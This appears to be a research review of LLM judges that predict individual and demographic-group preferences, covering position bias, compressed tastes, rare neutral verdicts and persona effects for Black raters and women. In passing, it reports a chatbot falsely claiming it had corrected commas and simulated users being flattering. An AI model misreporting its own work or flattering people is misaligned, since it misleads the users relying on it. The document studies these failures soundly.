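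The simulated users also resembled one another too closely. The researchers measured how much any two users' messages differed within the same domain, and the distances between real users barely overlapped with those between simulated users. This loss of variety was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real conversations varied most. Yet GPT-4o's rankings were, if anything, more accurate there than in unguided chat. A simulator can therefore be poor at reproducing what a person would say and still be relatively good at predicting which chatbot they would prefer.

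The simulated users also wrote in a different manner from real people. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, graded users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Real people scored 1.2 for flattery and excessive agreement, while simulated users scored 3.4. Real people scored 7.3 for naturalness and simulated users scored 2.3, although the grader was less consistent in judging the naturalness of simulated messages. The simulated users also repeated details from their profiles, which real people rarely did.

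This made the chatbots being ranked more opinionated, more specific and more flattering with simulated users than with real ones. GPT-4o was therefore ranking chatbots that behaved differently from those the participant had talked to, which may help explain why its tau fell by half when it held its own conversations.

Newer models can err in the opposite direction. *MIMESIS* (2026), which tests simulators on a person's next message rather than their rankings, describes a PRISM conversation with someone practising English small talk. The chatbot claimed to have corrected some missing commas, but the corrections weren't in its text. The real user accepted the explanation and carried on chatting, whereas three frontier models imitating the user pointed out the inconsistency. This is one example, but judges may have the same problem. A model trained to be a helpful assistant may prefer the answer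 that handles an error best, even when the person it is imitating didn't notice the error or didn't care.

### Position bias

GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order of the chatbots. The order was random, so each position should have received about 25% of the first-place rankings. Real participants came close, with 24.1% for the first position and 28.6% for the last. With transcripts, GPT-4o ranked the first chatbot highest 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. With its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%.

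In the own-conversations condition, at most 29% of its choices can have been unaffected by position. Such choices would be spread evenly over the four positions, and the last position received only 7.2% of first-place rankings, so the limit is 4 × 7.2%. The same calculation gives a limit of 60% for transcripts. The remaining choices may still have depended partly on what the chatbots wrote.

Random ordering stops this bias from favouring any one chatbot on average, but it doesn't correct the prediction for a particular person. This helps explain how GPT-4o could predict the group so much better than individuals. In the two main conditions, the four chatbots' popularity among simulated users had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with their popularity among real users. But a correlation that high is easy to get with only four chatbots, and in the transcript condition GPT-4o put the two trained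 models in the wrong order.

A developer could reduce position bias by presenting the same chatbots to the judge in several different orders and averaging the rankings. They could also check whether the bias is stronger for some groups, since position may affect the ranking more when a persona contains little information about what someone wants. This check needs no human ratings, but PRISM-X doesn't report it.

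### How much participants differ

According to the appendix, stable differences between participants account for 7% of the variance in tau with transcripts, 8% with seeded conversations and 5% with GPT-4o's own conversations. The rest is variation between sessions by the same person.

Those percentages are small, but a single tau is so noisy that even sizeable differences between people would make up only a small share of the total variance. If two people rank four items at random, the variance of tau is 26/108, or 0.24. The session-to-session variance in PRISM-X is also 0.23 to 0.24.

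The variance between participants is about 0.01 to 0.02, so the standard deviation is roughly 0.1 to 0.14, which is large next to mean taus of 0.11 and 0.22. If participants' underlying taus follow a bell curve, GPT-4o's tau with transcripts is below zero for about one person in twenty and above 0.44 for another one in twenty. With its own conversations, it is below zero for about one in six.

The data are too sparse to identify these people. Each participant contributed 3.7 sessions on average, so the margin of error on one person's mean tau is about 0.5. Some of the differences between participants may also come from how consistent each person is.

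The variance between participants limits how large group differences can be, because any gap between groups is part of that variance. If a group makes up a share q of the sample and its mean tau differs from everyone else's by g, the difference contributes q(1 − q)g² to the variance. This can't exceed the total, which is about 0.018 with transcripts.

The table applies this limit to four groups. It also estimates the smallest gap that a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming each group kept its share of the 497 participants in the simulation analysis.

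| Group compared with everyone else | Participants in PRISM-X | Largest gap in tau the variance allows | Smallest gap reliably detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 265 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Born in the US | 109 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Black participants | 50 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Muslims | 8 | 1.1 | 0.29 |

The figures rule out some extreme possibilities, such as GPT-4o having a tau of 0.44 for women and zero for everyone else, which would require more variation between participants than the study found. A tau of 0.28 for one half of the sample and 0.16 for the other is possible, and that difference would matter to anyone relying on the judge. For Muslims, the variance sets no useful limit, because the gap it allows, 1.1, would take the judge from its average of 0.22 almost to a perfectly reversed ranking.

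These limits are approximate because they rely on rounded variance estimates published without confidence intervals. Each limit also assumes that a single trait explains all the stable differences between people, so real gaps are likely to be much smaller.

### The missing comparison between groups

PRISM-X doesn't report GPT-4o's accuracy by age, sex, religion, ethnicity, education or country, so it can't show which users the judge predicted worst. Its simulation appendix compares only the domains, and no later analysis by demographic group appears to have been published as of December 2026.

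Judging by the table above, a breakdown by sex or by the larger regions would be worthwhile. It would reveal little about the smallest groups, some of which shrank disproportionately between the two studies. Overall, 35% of PRISM's participants returned, but only 14 of the 60 born in Asia (23%) did. Only two participants were Hindu, all 14 born in the Middle East came from Israel, and 47 of the 49 born in Africa came from South Africa.

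Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of the original PRISM ratings gives some indication of how much demographics could help. They used a statistical model of features such as length and relevance to predict which of two answers a participant rated higher. Without any information about the participant, the model was right on 65.8% of pairs. Adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval 0.26 to 0.85).

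The participants had stable individual tastes, especially about length. But when the researchers estimated each person's tastes separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations showed that about six conversations per person would typically produce a correlation this low even when the differences are real. PRISM data can therefore show that people differ, but can't reliably show what each person likes.

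Even when demographic prediction is weak, a judge may serve some groups worse than others. A judge that ignores demographics and predicts the majority's taste for everyone will do worse on any group whose taste differs. If that group is small, the extra errors will barely lower overall accuracy.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better, as might a judge with a richer persona. But in a related task, simulating survey answers, Chen and colleagues' benchmark found that more capable models exaggerated the influence of demographics at least as much as a small one. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' predictions. If judges of chat answers also exaggerate the influence of demographics, their largest errors could fall on people who are unlike the typical member of their own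 group, and a comparison of group averages could miss those errors.

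## Individual raters who are hard to imitate whatever their group

Kirk and colleagues found stable differences in how well GPT-4o predicted individual PRISM-X participants, but about four sessions per person were too few to show who was hard to predict or why. *PERSONAJUDGE* covers far fewer people but has much more data on each, with 4,200 judgments from 32 professional annotators. The annotators gave their preferences between chatbot answers, but in other people's conversations rather than their own.

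### The experiment

The study used 1,400 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection in which each conversation has two alternative replies. Annotators chose the more helpful reply for half of the conversations and the more harmless one for the other half. They could also answer "neutral". Three annotators judged each conversation. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both tasks, and each annotator made 100 judgments per task.

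The personas contained no demographics. They consisted of examples of the annotator's earlier choices, to which the researchers could add two kinds of evidence:

- **Interface telemetry:** a log of the annotator's clicks, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses, which the software recorded automatically.
- **Explanations:** transcripts of the annotator watching a replay of their own session and explaining the decision aloud. This took about five minutes per judgment, while the judgment itself took about one.

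The experiment tested four combinations of evidence, each with one, two, four or eight examples and each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier), for a total of 64 settings. In each setting, the judge predicted 60 of an annotator's judgments, using examples from the other 40. It first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference, then, if so, which reply they would choose. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

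### What the personal evidence added

The table gives average agreement across the four models and, where there was a persona, the four numbers of examples.

| Evidence in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and telemetry | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices, telemetry and explanations | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Past choices and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

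Adding explanations to the examples helped most. With eight examples that included explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% on harmlessness, a persona gain of 9.9 points, and 55.8% on helpfulness, a gain of 5.8. This setting was one of the best of the 64 tested, so the true gains are probably smaller. The average gain across all settings was 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. After correction for testing so many settings, only three gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness were significant.

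Telemetry often made predictions worse. Of the 35 combinations of task and setting that predicted no better than the same model without a persona, 25 included telemetry. The prompt contained a raw list of events with timestamps and screen coordinates, which is hard to interpret. A summary, such as how long the annotator spent reading each reply, might work better.

The judges did learn something about individuals. Their agreement with an annotator was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness when they predicted from other annotators' examples instead of that annotator's own.

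Personal evidence mostly helped with annotators whom the models predicted badly without a persona. On harmlessness, the models without a persona agreed with six annotators less than 40% of the time. Personal evidence raised agreement with those six by about 17 points on average but lowered it by about three points for the other 15. On helpfulness, agreement was below 40% for five annotators. Personal evidence raised it by about ten points for those five and lowered it by about one point for the other 16.

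Annotator 17 is the most extreme case. On harmlessness, the models matched this person's judgments only 12% of the time without a persona, far worse than guessing. With four examples, they matched 78%.

### Neutral verdicts

Judges probably did so badly on annotator 17 because this person often answered "neutral", which the models almost never did without a persona. On harmlessness, annotators chose neutral 43.9% of the time and the models between 0.9% and 2.3%. On helpfulness, annotators chose it 31.1% of the time and the models between 0.1% and 4.0%.

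A judge that never answers neutral is wrong whenever the annotator is neutral. Annotators' neutral verdicts therefore account for roughly 80% of the ordinary judges' errors on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. When annotators had a preference, the judges matched it roughly 80% of the time on harmlessness and 70% on helpfulness. Personal examples made the models answer neutral more often, but still much less often than the annotators did. That increase also explains why predictions got worse for some people, since extra neutral answers are mostly errors for someone who nearly always has a preference.

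Other judges share this weakness. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, a 2025 comparison of human and model verdicts on chatbot answers, found that GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that model judges picked a winner about as often when human annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

The personalized judges tended to be less accurate on helpfulness for annotators who answered neutral more often (correlation −0.89). The correlation was only −0.27 on harmlessness, possibly because someone who nearly always answers neutral becomes easy to predict once the judge has seen a few examples. The helpfulness figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers made the judge always choose a reply for two annotators who rarely answered neutral.

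Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one also tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). The judges' accuracy for a given person was much less consistent across the two tasks (correlation 0.18). Ten people are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but how often someone chooses neutral seems more stable than how hard they are to predict.

The judges had little opportunity to learn this habit because the researchers balanced the examples between neutral verdicts and preferences. Someone who chose neutral 70% of the time could therefore look much like someone who chose it 30% of the time. A rule that always predicted each annotator's most common verdict did about as well as the average personalized judge. It was 1.9 points better on harmlessness and 4.2 points worse on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.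 The best setting beat this rule by eight or nine points.

This kind of error can't appear in a test that leaves out ties, as Dong and colleagues' 2024 test on PRISM did. In such a test, people who often see little difference between two answers contribute fewer pairs.

### Distance from the group

Annotators who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict. The researchers compared each annotator's verdicts with the majority verdict of the others who judged the same conversations. The correlation between disagreement and the judge's accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. The correlation remained after controlling for how often each annotator chose "neutral", although on helpfulness it then fell just short of statistical significance.

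The researchers also looked at the verdicts on which an annotator departed from the majority, about a fifth of the total. The personalized judges got 36% to 37% of these right, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing at random among three options. The researchers treat this result as evidence that the judges captured individual preferences, because a judge that always predicted the majority verdict would get all of these wrong. The comparison with other annotators' examples is better evidence.

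The study can't show whether the dissenters had unusual tastes or were just inconsistent, because nobody judged the same conversation twice. Without repeat judgments, there is also no estimate of the highest accuracy a model could reach for each person. Prediction accuracy for individual people ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness, but each figure comes from only 60 test judgments, so some of that spread is chance.

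*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) shows how hard it is to measure how unusual a user's tastes are. It ranked chatbots separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with one standard scoring method and 0.04 with another. Users' tastes can't differ by both amounts, so at least one figure reflects the scoring method more than the users' tastes.

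### How dissent can look like a group problem

A judge that always predicts the answer most people prefer will be right about a rater only as often as that rater agrees with the majority, however capable the model is. Its accuracy will be 80% for someone who agrees with the majority on 80% of pairs, and 40% for someone who agrees on only 40%.

Now suppose nurses and engineers both include these two kinds of people, but in different proportions:

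| | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| People who usually agree with the crowd (judge right 80% of the time) | 90 | 60 |
| Dissenters (judge right 40% of the time) | 10 | 40 |
| Agreement across the whole group | 76% | 64% |

The judge looks 12 points worse on engineers, but it makes the same predictions for an engineer and a nurse with the same tastes, so correcting stereotypes of engineers would not close the gap. A similar gap would appear if engineers chose "neutral" more often and the judge never did.

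A researcher could check for this by comparing nurses and engineers who disagree with the crowd equally often. If the gap disappears, the judge does worse on engineers only because they disagree with the crowd more often. *PERSONAJUDGE* doesn't report its annotators' demographics, so nobody can run this check on its data.

The check doesn't establish whether the judge is fair to engineers, because who counts as a dissenter depends on who the raters are. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that when two groups differ, their pooled preference is further from the smaller group's. For example, if 70% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group prefer answer A, and the larger group makes up 90% of raters, the pooled figure is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66%. This is 4 points from the larger group's preference and 36 points from the smaller group's.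 If the group sizes were reversed, the dissenters would be in the other group.

If a group's dissenters agree with one another, the judge could learn their shared taste from other members of the group, and more ratings from that group should help. If each dissents in a different way, the judge needs each person's own past choices.

Strong dissenters may be rare among professional raters. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines minority users as people who match the majority verdict less than half the time. In a dataset where people chose between summaries of Reddit posts, the five annotators who rated the most matched the majority 81% to 87% of the time. The only clear minority users in the paper's three datasets were synthetic. Five professional raters of summaries are weak evidence about chatbot users in general, who aren't trained in what to prefer.

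### Compression towards typical tastes

A judge can predict different answers for different people and still make those people seem more alike than they are. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* measures this using the preferences of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers, though it concerns shopping rather than chatbot answers.

The researchers trained a model to represent each reviewer's tastes as a point in a mathematical space where people with similar preferences are close together. They then had two open-weight language models adopt personas and react to a selection of products, and placed those personas in the same space. Some personas were based on a real user's history, and others were free-form descriptions.

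Their main result uses a measure called coverage. Each real user has a neighbourhood that extends just far enough to include a set number of the nearest other real users. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated persona. For example, if there are 100 real users and all the personas cluster around the most typical ones, so that only seven users have a persona in their neighbourhood, coverage is 7%, even if those personas are very accurate.

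Personas based on real histories matched the overall distribution of tastes far better than free-form ones did, but only 4.6% to 9.4% of real users had a persona with tastes close to theirs. This coverage can be low because there are too few personas, but the personas were also much too similar to each other. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of tastes point in the same direction, was 0.94 to 0.99, while for comparable real users it was 0.56 to 0.68.

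This problem barely showed in the usual accuracy scores. The personas ranked products correctly 72% to 85% of the time, probably because many products are better or worse for almost everyone. *CrowdLLM* (2025), which also used Amazon reviews, similarly found too little variety in simulated product ratings, even when the prompt included text from users' own evaluations.

Compression does the most harm to people with unusual tastes. Suppose people differ in how strongly scented they like their soap, with an average of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a judge predicts only a quarter of each person's distance from that average. It predicts 52 for someone whose ideal is 58 and 60 for someone whose ideal is 90, so it still puts the two people in the right order. But if they choose between soaps at 55 and 85, the judge predicts that both will pick the milder one, which is right for the first person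 and wrong for the second.

Much of the missing variation seems to be stable rather than noise. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) analysed survey data from about 2,000 people who answered the same questions twice. After they subtracted the average answer to each question, 61% of the remaining variation was stable from one occasion to the next. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The language model captured about a tenth of this stable, question-specific variation, while the person's own earlier answer captured 58%.

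The results varied widely by topic. On ten questions about support for policies, the model's predictions of these question-specific differences accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, they accounted for only 0.4%, although people's stable differences were about as large there. The personas may have contained more information relevant to policies, or the model may have used that information better.

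Making the simulated answers more varied doesn't solve the problem. In another of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, fine-tuning a model on human answers increased the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model predicted unusual answers for the wrong people, so its predictions became less accurate about what distinguished each person.

Compression can also pull a person's simulated answers towards those of a typical member of their own group, as Chen and colleagues' survey benchmark suggested. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found the same problem in three US surveys, where party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones.

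## Race, gender and education in ratings of offensive, polite and intimate text

The annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* who most often disagreed with the majority were hard to predict, but that study didn't report who they were. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared judges with raters who had reported their gender, age, race and education. The raters scored how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were, rather than choosing between chatbot answers. The study measured group-level accuracy by comparing the judge's ratings with each group's ratings of the same text.

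The data contain 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people, all on a five-point scale. The offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN, which *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei, 2023) describes as representative of the US population in sex, age and race. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each persona contained only one or two facts, such as the person's race and age bracket. The researchers left out groups with too few raters, including Hispanic and non-binary people.

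### How the score works

Occhipinti and colleagues didn't ask the judge for a single rating. They recorded the probability it gave to each of the five options and compared those probabilities with the share of the group's raters who chose each option. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. On a five-point scale the largest possible distance is 4, so the score is

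s = 1 − distance / 4

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the judge puts every item at one end of the scale and all the raters chose the other. The persona gain, Δs, is the change in this score when the judge is given the persona, with the same raters used for both measurements.

One Reddit comment in the study criticises politicians who make laws about women's bodies. Of the four men who rated it, two chose the second-lowest option and two the middle one. Of the four women, two chose the lowest option, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups average 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the women's ratings are much more spread out.

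The distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals, counted up from the lowest option. The men's running totals are 0%, 50%, 100% and 100%, and those of Llama 3.1 70B with a male persona are 12%, 58%, 86% and 99%. The gaps are 12, 8, 14 and 1 percentage points, so the distance is 0.35 and the score is 1 − 0.35/4, or about 0.91. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| Prediction | Score against the men | Score against the women |
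|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.758 | 0.638 |
| Persona of the same gender | 0.913 | 0.675 |
| Persona gain (Δs) | +0.155 | +0.038 |
| 20% on every option | 0.775 | 0.850 |

Both personas helped here, but the female persona helped much less. It lowered the judge's average rating from 0.62 to 0.05, far below the women's real average of 0.375.

The last row of the table shows a judge that has no information about the comment or the raters. It easily outperforms the female persona, because the women's ratings are spread across the whole scale. A judge can therefore score better by spreading its probability across the scale when a group's ratings vary widely. But when a group has only one rater per text, as was often the case for Black and Asian raters, a judge does best by putting all its probability on the group's median rating, even if the group as a whole is divided.

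Occhipinti and colleagues ran two checks for these problems. In one, they kept one random rater from each group for every text. In the other, they tested only whether the judge's most likely option was also the group's most common one, ignoring the spread.

### Which raters the judges match without a persona

Averaged over the three tasks, every model's ratings were closest to those of college-educated raters, and most models were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. The models matched men and women almost equally well, with average gaps below 0.01. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, were generally closest to the oldest raters, those in their sixties. Most instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, were closest to raters aged 18 to 24.

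The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the judge's probability one step further from Black raters' answers. Much of the base models' gap disappeared when the researchers used one rater per group, so that gap partly reflects how many people rated each text. The tuned models' gap also shrank but remained in every model.

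The pattern was weaker for offensiveness, where the tuned models' average gap between White and Black raters was 0.023 and three of the 12 models were no closer to White raters than to Black ones. Nine of the 12 were closest to people with a high-school education or less. A judge without a persona therefore doesn't always rate like a White graduate.

Earlier studies of the same data found a similar racial gap. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, tested nine models, including GPT-4, and found them all closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones on both offensiveness and politeness. These results show that the gap appears in many models, but not that it would appear with other raters. According to Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views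 on contentious topics*, only 65 of the 262 people who rated offensiveness were non-White, so there were even fewer Black raters.

### Which groups a persona helps and harms

Adding a persona made almost no difference to the tuned judges' average score, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Scores rose for White people, men, college graduates and people with a high-school education or less. They fell for Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was for Black raters, whom the judges matched less well when told to answer as a Black person than when given no persona (−0.033, 95% interval −0.048 to −0.020).

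Most of the harm from personas was in predicting offensiveness ratings, where the loss was 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 each for Asian raters and women, and 0.087 for Black women. The loss for Black women is equivalent to moving 35% of the judge's probability one step further from their real answers. On intimacy, only Black raters had a reliable loss, of 0.018. No minority persona made predictions of politeness ratings worse.

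Occhipinti and colleagues' summary, that personas help with majority groups and hurt with minority groups, fits race better than the other traits. Women are about half the population, so they are not a minority in number. The high-school persona helped while the graduate one hurt, and no age bracket showed a clear effect in tuned models.

Larger tuned judges tended to match raters better overall (correlation 0.85), but across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation with the persona gain (0.02). The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether today's best commercial models make the same errors.

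The intervals probably understate the uncertainty because they mainly reflect variation between models. Each person rated about 50 comments for the offensiveness task, so a few unusual raters could affect many of the comparisons. A new sample of Black raters would be a stronger test than another 20 models.

Two other studies of the same ratings also found that personas often worsen predictions, but they disagree about where. Sun and colleagues found that naming the group increased GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors in predicting Black raters' politeness scores but helped GPT-3.5 predict their offensiveness scores. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the available demographic facts on five small open-weight models. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding race lowered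 Llama's agreement on politeness from 0.349 to 0.252 but raised Qwen's on offensiveness from 0.205 to 0.256.

This is nearly the reverse of Occhipinti and colleagues' pattern, though the measures differ. Sun and colleagues compared the judge with each group's average rating. Kamruzzaman and colleagues didn't break down their results by group, so adding race to the persona could have improved Qwen's overall agreement while reducing its agreement with Black raters. The evidence that personas are unreliable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they worsen predictions most for Black raters' judgments of offensiveness.

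Adding more demographic facts didn't help either. Across the five tasks that Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested, judges that improved at all usually did best with one to three facts, and a persona with every available fact was never the best.

### Exaggerated differences

Black raters rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1. The Black persona raised the tuned judges' ratings by 0.080, about 50% more than the real difference. The female persona raised the judges' ratings by 0.039, although women's actual ratings were almost exactly average (+0.003).

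This comparison is fair only if the judge's ratings were about right before it received the persona, because the correct shift would be different if they were too high or too low for everyone. Comparing two personas avoids most of this problem, since both start from the same judge. The following table shows one group's published shift minus another's.

| Task and comparison | Real raters | Base models | Tuned models |
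|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness: women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness: Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness: Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy: Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy: Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |

The exaggeration is clear for offensiveness but not for the other tasks. Tuned models predicted the difference between Black and White raters almost exactly on intimacy but got the direction of that difference wrong on politeness. They also came close to the real difference between Asian and White raters on politeness, correctly predicting that Asian raters would give lower scores. Occhipinti and colleagues count this as an error because the Asian persona raised the judges' ratings, though by less than the White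 persona did, while Asian raters gave below-average scores.

Exaggeration alone can't explain the harm to Black raters. If the tuned judges had started at the overall human average, they would have been 0.052 below Black raters. Raising their ratings by 0.080 would have brought them closer, to 0.028 above. Instead, the judges' score fell by 0.074, nearly as much as their ratings rose. This suggests that the judges already rated the comments at least as offensive as Black raters did. If so, even a shift of the correct size would have made them less accurate.

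Politeness shows the opposite effect. Without a persona, the judges gave the emails an average of 0.38, while the human average was 0.58. Almost any increase therefore brought the ratings closer to the human ones, even if it got the differences between groups wrong. Only 5 of the 11 personas that Occhipinti and colleagues examined moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed from the average. The lack of harm on politeness is therefore weak evidence that the judges modeled minority raters' views any better there.

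A developer could correct a general error like this by adding a constant to all the ratings, without using personas. To test a persona fairly, the developer would make that correction first, then check whether adding the persona still helped.

Some of the shift may also be unrelated to demographics. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) included placebo personas that gave irrelevant facts such as a house number, zodiac sign and favourite colour. Occhipinti and colleagues had no such control. An effect common to all personas could explain part of the size of each shift, but not why the White persona lowered offensiveness ratings while the Black one raised them.

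### Base and instruction-tuned models

Eleven of the models were available in both a base and a tuned version with the same pretraining, so any difference between the two arose after pretraining. The average persona gain was positive for every gender, race and education group in the base versions, but negative for four of those groups in the tuned versions. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning may be a source of the unequal effects.

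Base models spread their probability more evenly than tuned models, averaging 0.92 against 0.27 on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 1 (equal probability for every option). This could explain why personas helped them more, but personas also changed which answer the base models favoured. Counting only each judge's most likely option raised the base models' average gain from 0.014 to 0.032 and left the tuned models' average near zero. The effect kept the same direction in 14 of the 16 groups.

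The comparison doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible. Developers usually train models on example answers, then on human preferences, and often for safety as well. Any of these stages could make a model predict that minority groups take offence more easily. Testing copies of a model saved between stages would help separate their effects. The studies also don't establish who supplied the tuning data.

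Refusals probably don't explain the tuned judges' losses. Sun and colleagues suspected that safety training was interfering with their results, because GPT-3.5 and Tulu 2 often refused to give a rating, especially when the prompt mentioned Black people. Occhipinti and colleagues' tuned models, however, put at least 99.7% of their next-word probability on the five rating options, and adding a persona barely changed that.

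The two versions also received the question in different formats, with the usual chat format for tuned models and plain text for base models. People normally use each type this way, but it means that tuning wasn't the only difference. Running the tuned models on plain text would show how much the format matters.

Base models also had more room to improve. They tended to overrate offensiveness, and most personas lowered their ratings, so some of their gain came from correcting a general error, as it did on politeness. Base models didn't predict group differences reliably either. In the comparison of personas above, they predicted the difference between Black and White raters well on offensiveness but got its direction wrong on politeness.

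Switching to a base model would not help a developer either. Without personas, tuned models scored 0.077 higher than base models on average. Personas raised base models' scores by only 0.014, so a tuned judge without a persona still scored about 0.06 higher than a base judge with one.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) suggest a different explanation for why judges fit some groups badly, which is that the models share pretraining text. They tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families on four sets of harmful or offensive text and found that the models were consistently further from the same groups of raters. But all four models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't separate the effects of pretraining and tuning.

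Both explanations could be right. The base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were already closer to White raters, although the size of that gap is uncertain. Personas made predictions worse only in the tuned versions. Pretraining might explain much of which raters a judge matches by default, and tuning might explain how it responds to a persona.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models, which are often used in preference tuning. Prompting them to reflect a particular demographic group did not reliably improve their performance, and most did better on survey opinions without such a prompt. This fits the idea that preference tuning contributes to the problem, but the study doesn't show that a poor reward model causes a chatbot's persona errors.

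### Difficult texts and sensitive raters

A judge can look biased against a group because that group rated harder texts, or because its members disagree more with one another. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, using about 220,000 ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful text. They used three models without personas, so their results show how the judges rate by default but not whether personas improve their predictions.

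The models matched Black raters less well than White raters in all five datasets, and no other demographic gap appeared in all five. The gaps between men and women and between Hispanic and White raters changed direction from one dataset to another. On the POPQUORN comments, GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.67 with White raters' averages and 0.42 with Black raters' averages. Part of that gap may exist because fewer Black people rated each comment, which makes their averages noisier.

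The researchers then predicted whether the model and an individual rater would give exactly the same answer. This avoids the problem of noisy averages. They considered three possible confounders:

- **Difficulty:** how evenly the raters' answers were spread for that text.
- **Sensitivity:** how offensive the person found the text compared with others who rated it.
- **Group agreement:** how close the person's answer was to the average for their own gender or ethnic group.

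Race, gender and the choice of dataset explained very little of how often models agreed with people, with a fit of 0.015 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. Adding the confounders and the rating itself raised the fit to 0.213. Models agreed less often with people on difficult texts and more often with sensitive raters.

The gap for Black raters grew slightly with these controls. Black raters then had about 11% lower odds of exact agreement than White raters. If a model exactly matched 60% of White raters' answers, it would match about 57% of comparable Black raters' answers. The difference is small for any one rating, but it could matter to a system that moderates millions of comments.

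Researchers should not necessarily control for sensitivity. If Black people rate a comment as more offensive because of their experience of racism, their sensitivity is part of the group difference that the judge should predict. Controlling for it would limit the comparison to Black and White raters who react equally strongly.

Alipour and colleagues' study supports the finding that judges match Black raters less well by default. It is stronger evidence than further tests on POPQUORN would be, because it also uses other raters. It weakens broader claims about women or about minorities in general. It has little bearing on the persona losses in Occhipinti and colleagues' study, because Δs compares two predictions for the same text and raters, so a difficult text can't make Δs negative unless the persona also makes the prediction worse.

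Brown and colleagues are more sceptical that demographics matter. They tested three models on four datasets, again without personas, and the estimated chance of agreement for each demographic group fell between 46% and 55%. Disagreement among the human raters predicted agreement much better than demographics did. The models were closer to White raters on POPQUORN but closer to non-White raters on NLPositionality, a dataset of toxic comments.

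However, Brown and colleagues combined all non-White raters into one group, which could hide a gap for Black raters. On NLPositionality, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.66 with White raters, 0.65 with Asian raters and 0.41 with Black raters. There were almost three times as many Asian raters as Black raters, so the combined group would mostly reflect the Asian raters, whom the model matched well.

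### Hate speech

Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, tested whether personas from different groups disagree as much as real people do. They used a dataset of about 40,000 social-media comments and removed every "unsure" rating, which left only verdicts of hate or no hate. They took each group's majority verdict and measured agreement between groups with Cohen's kappa.

| Groups compared | Real raters | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
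|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
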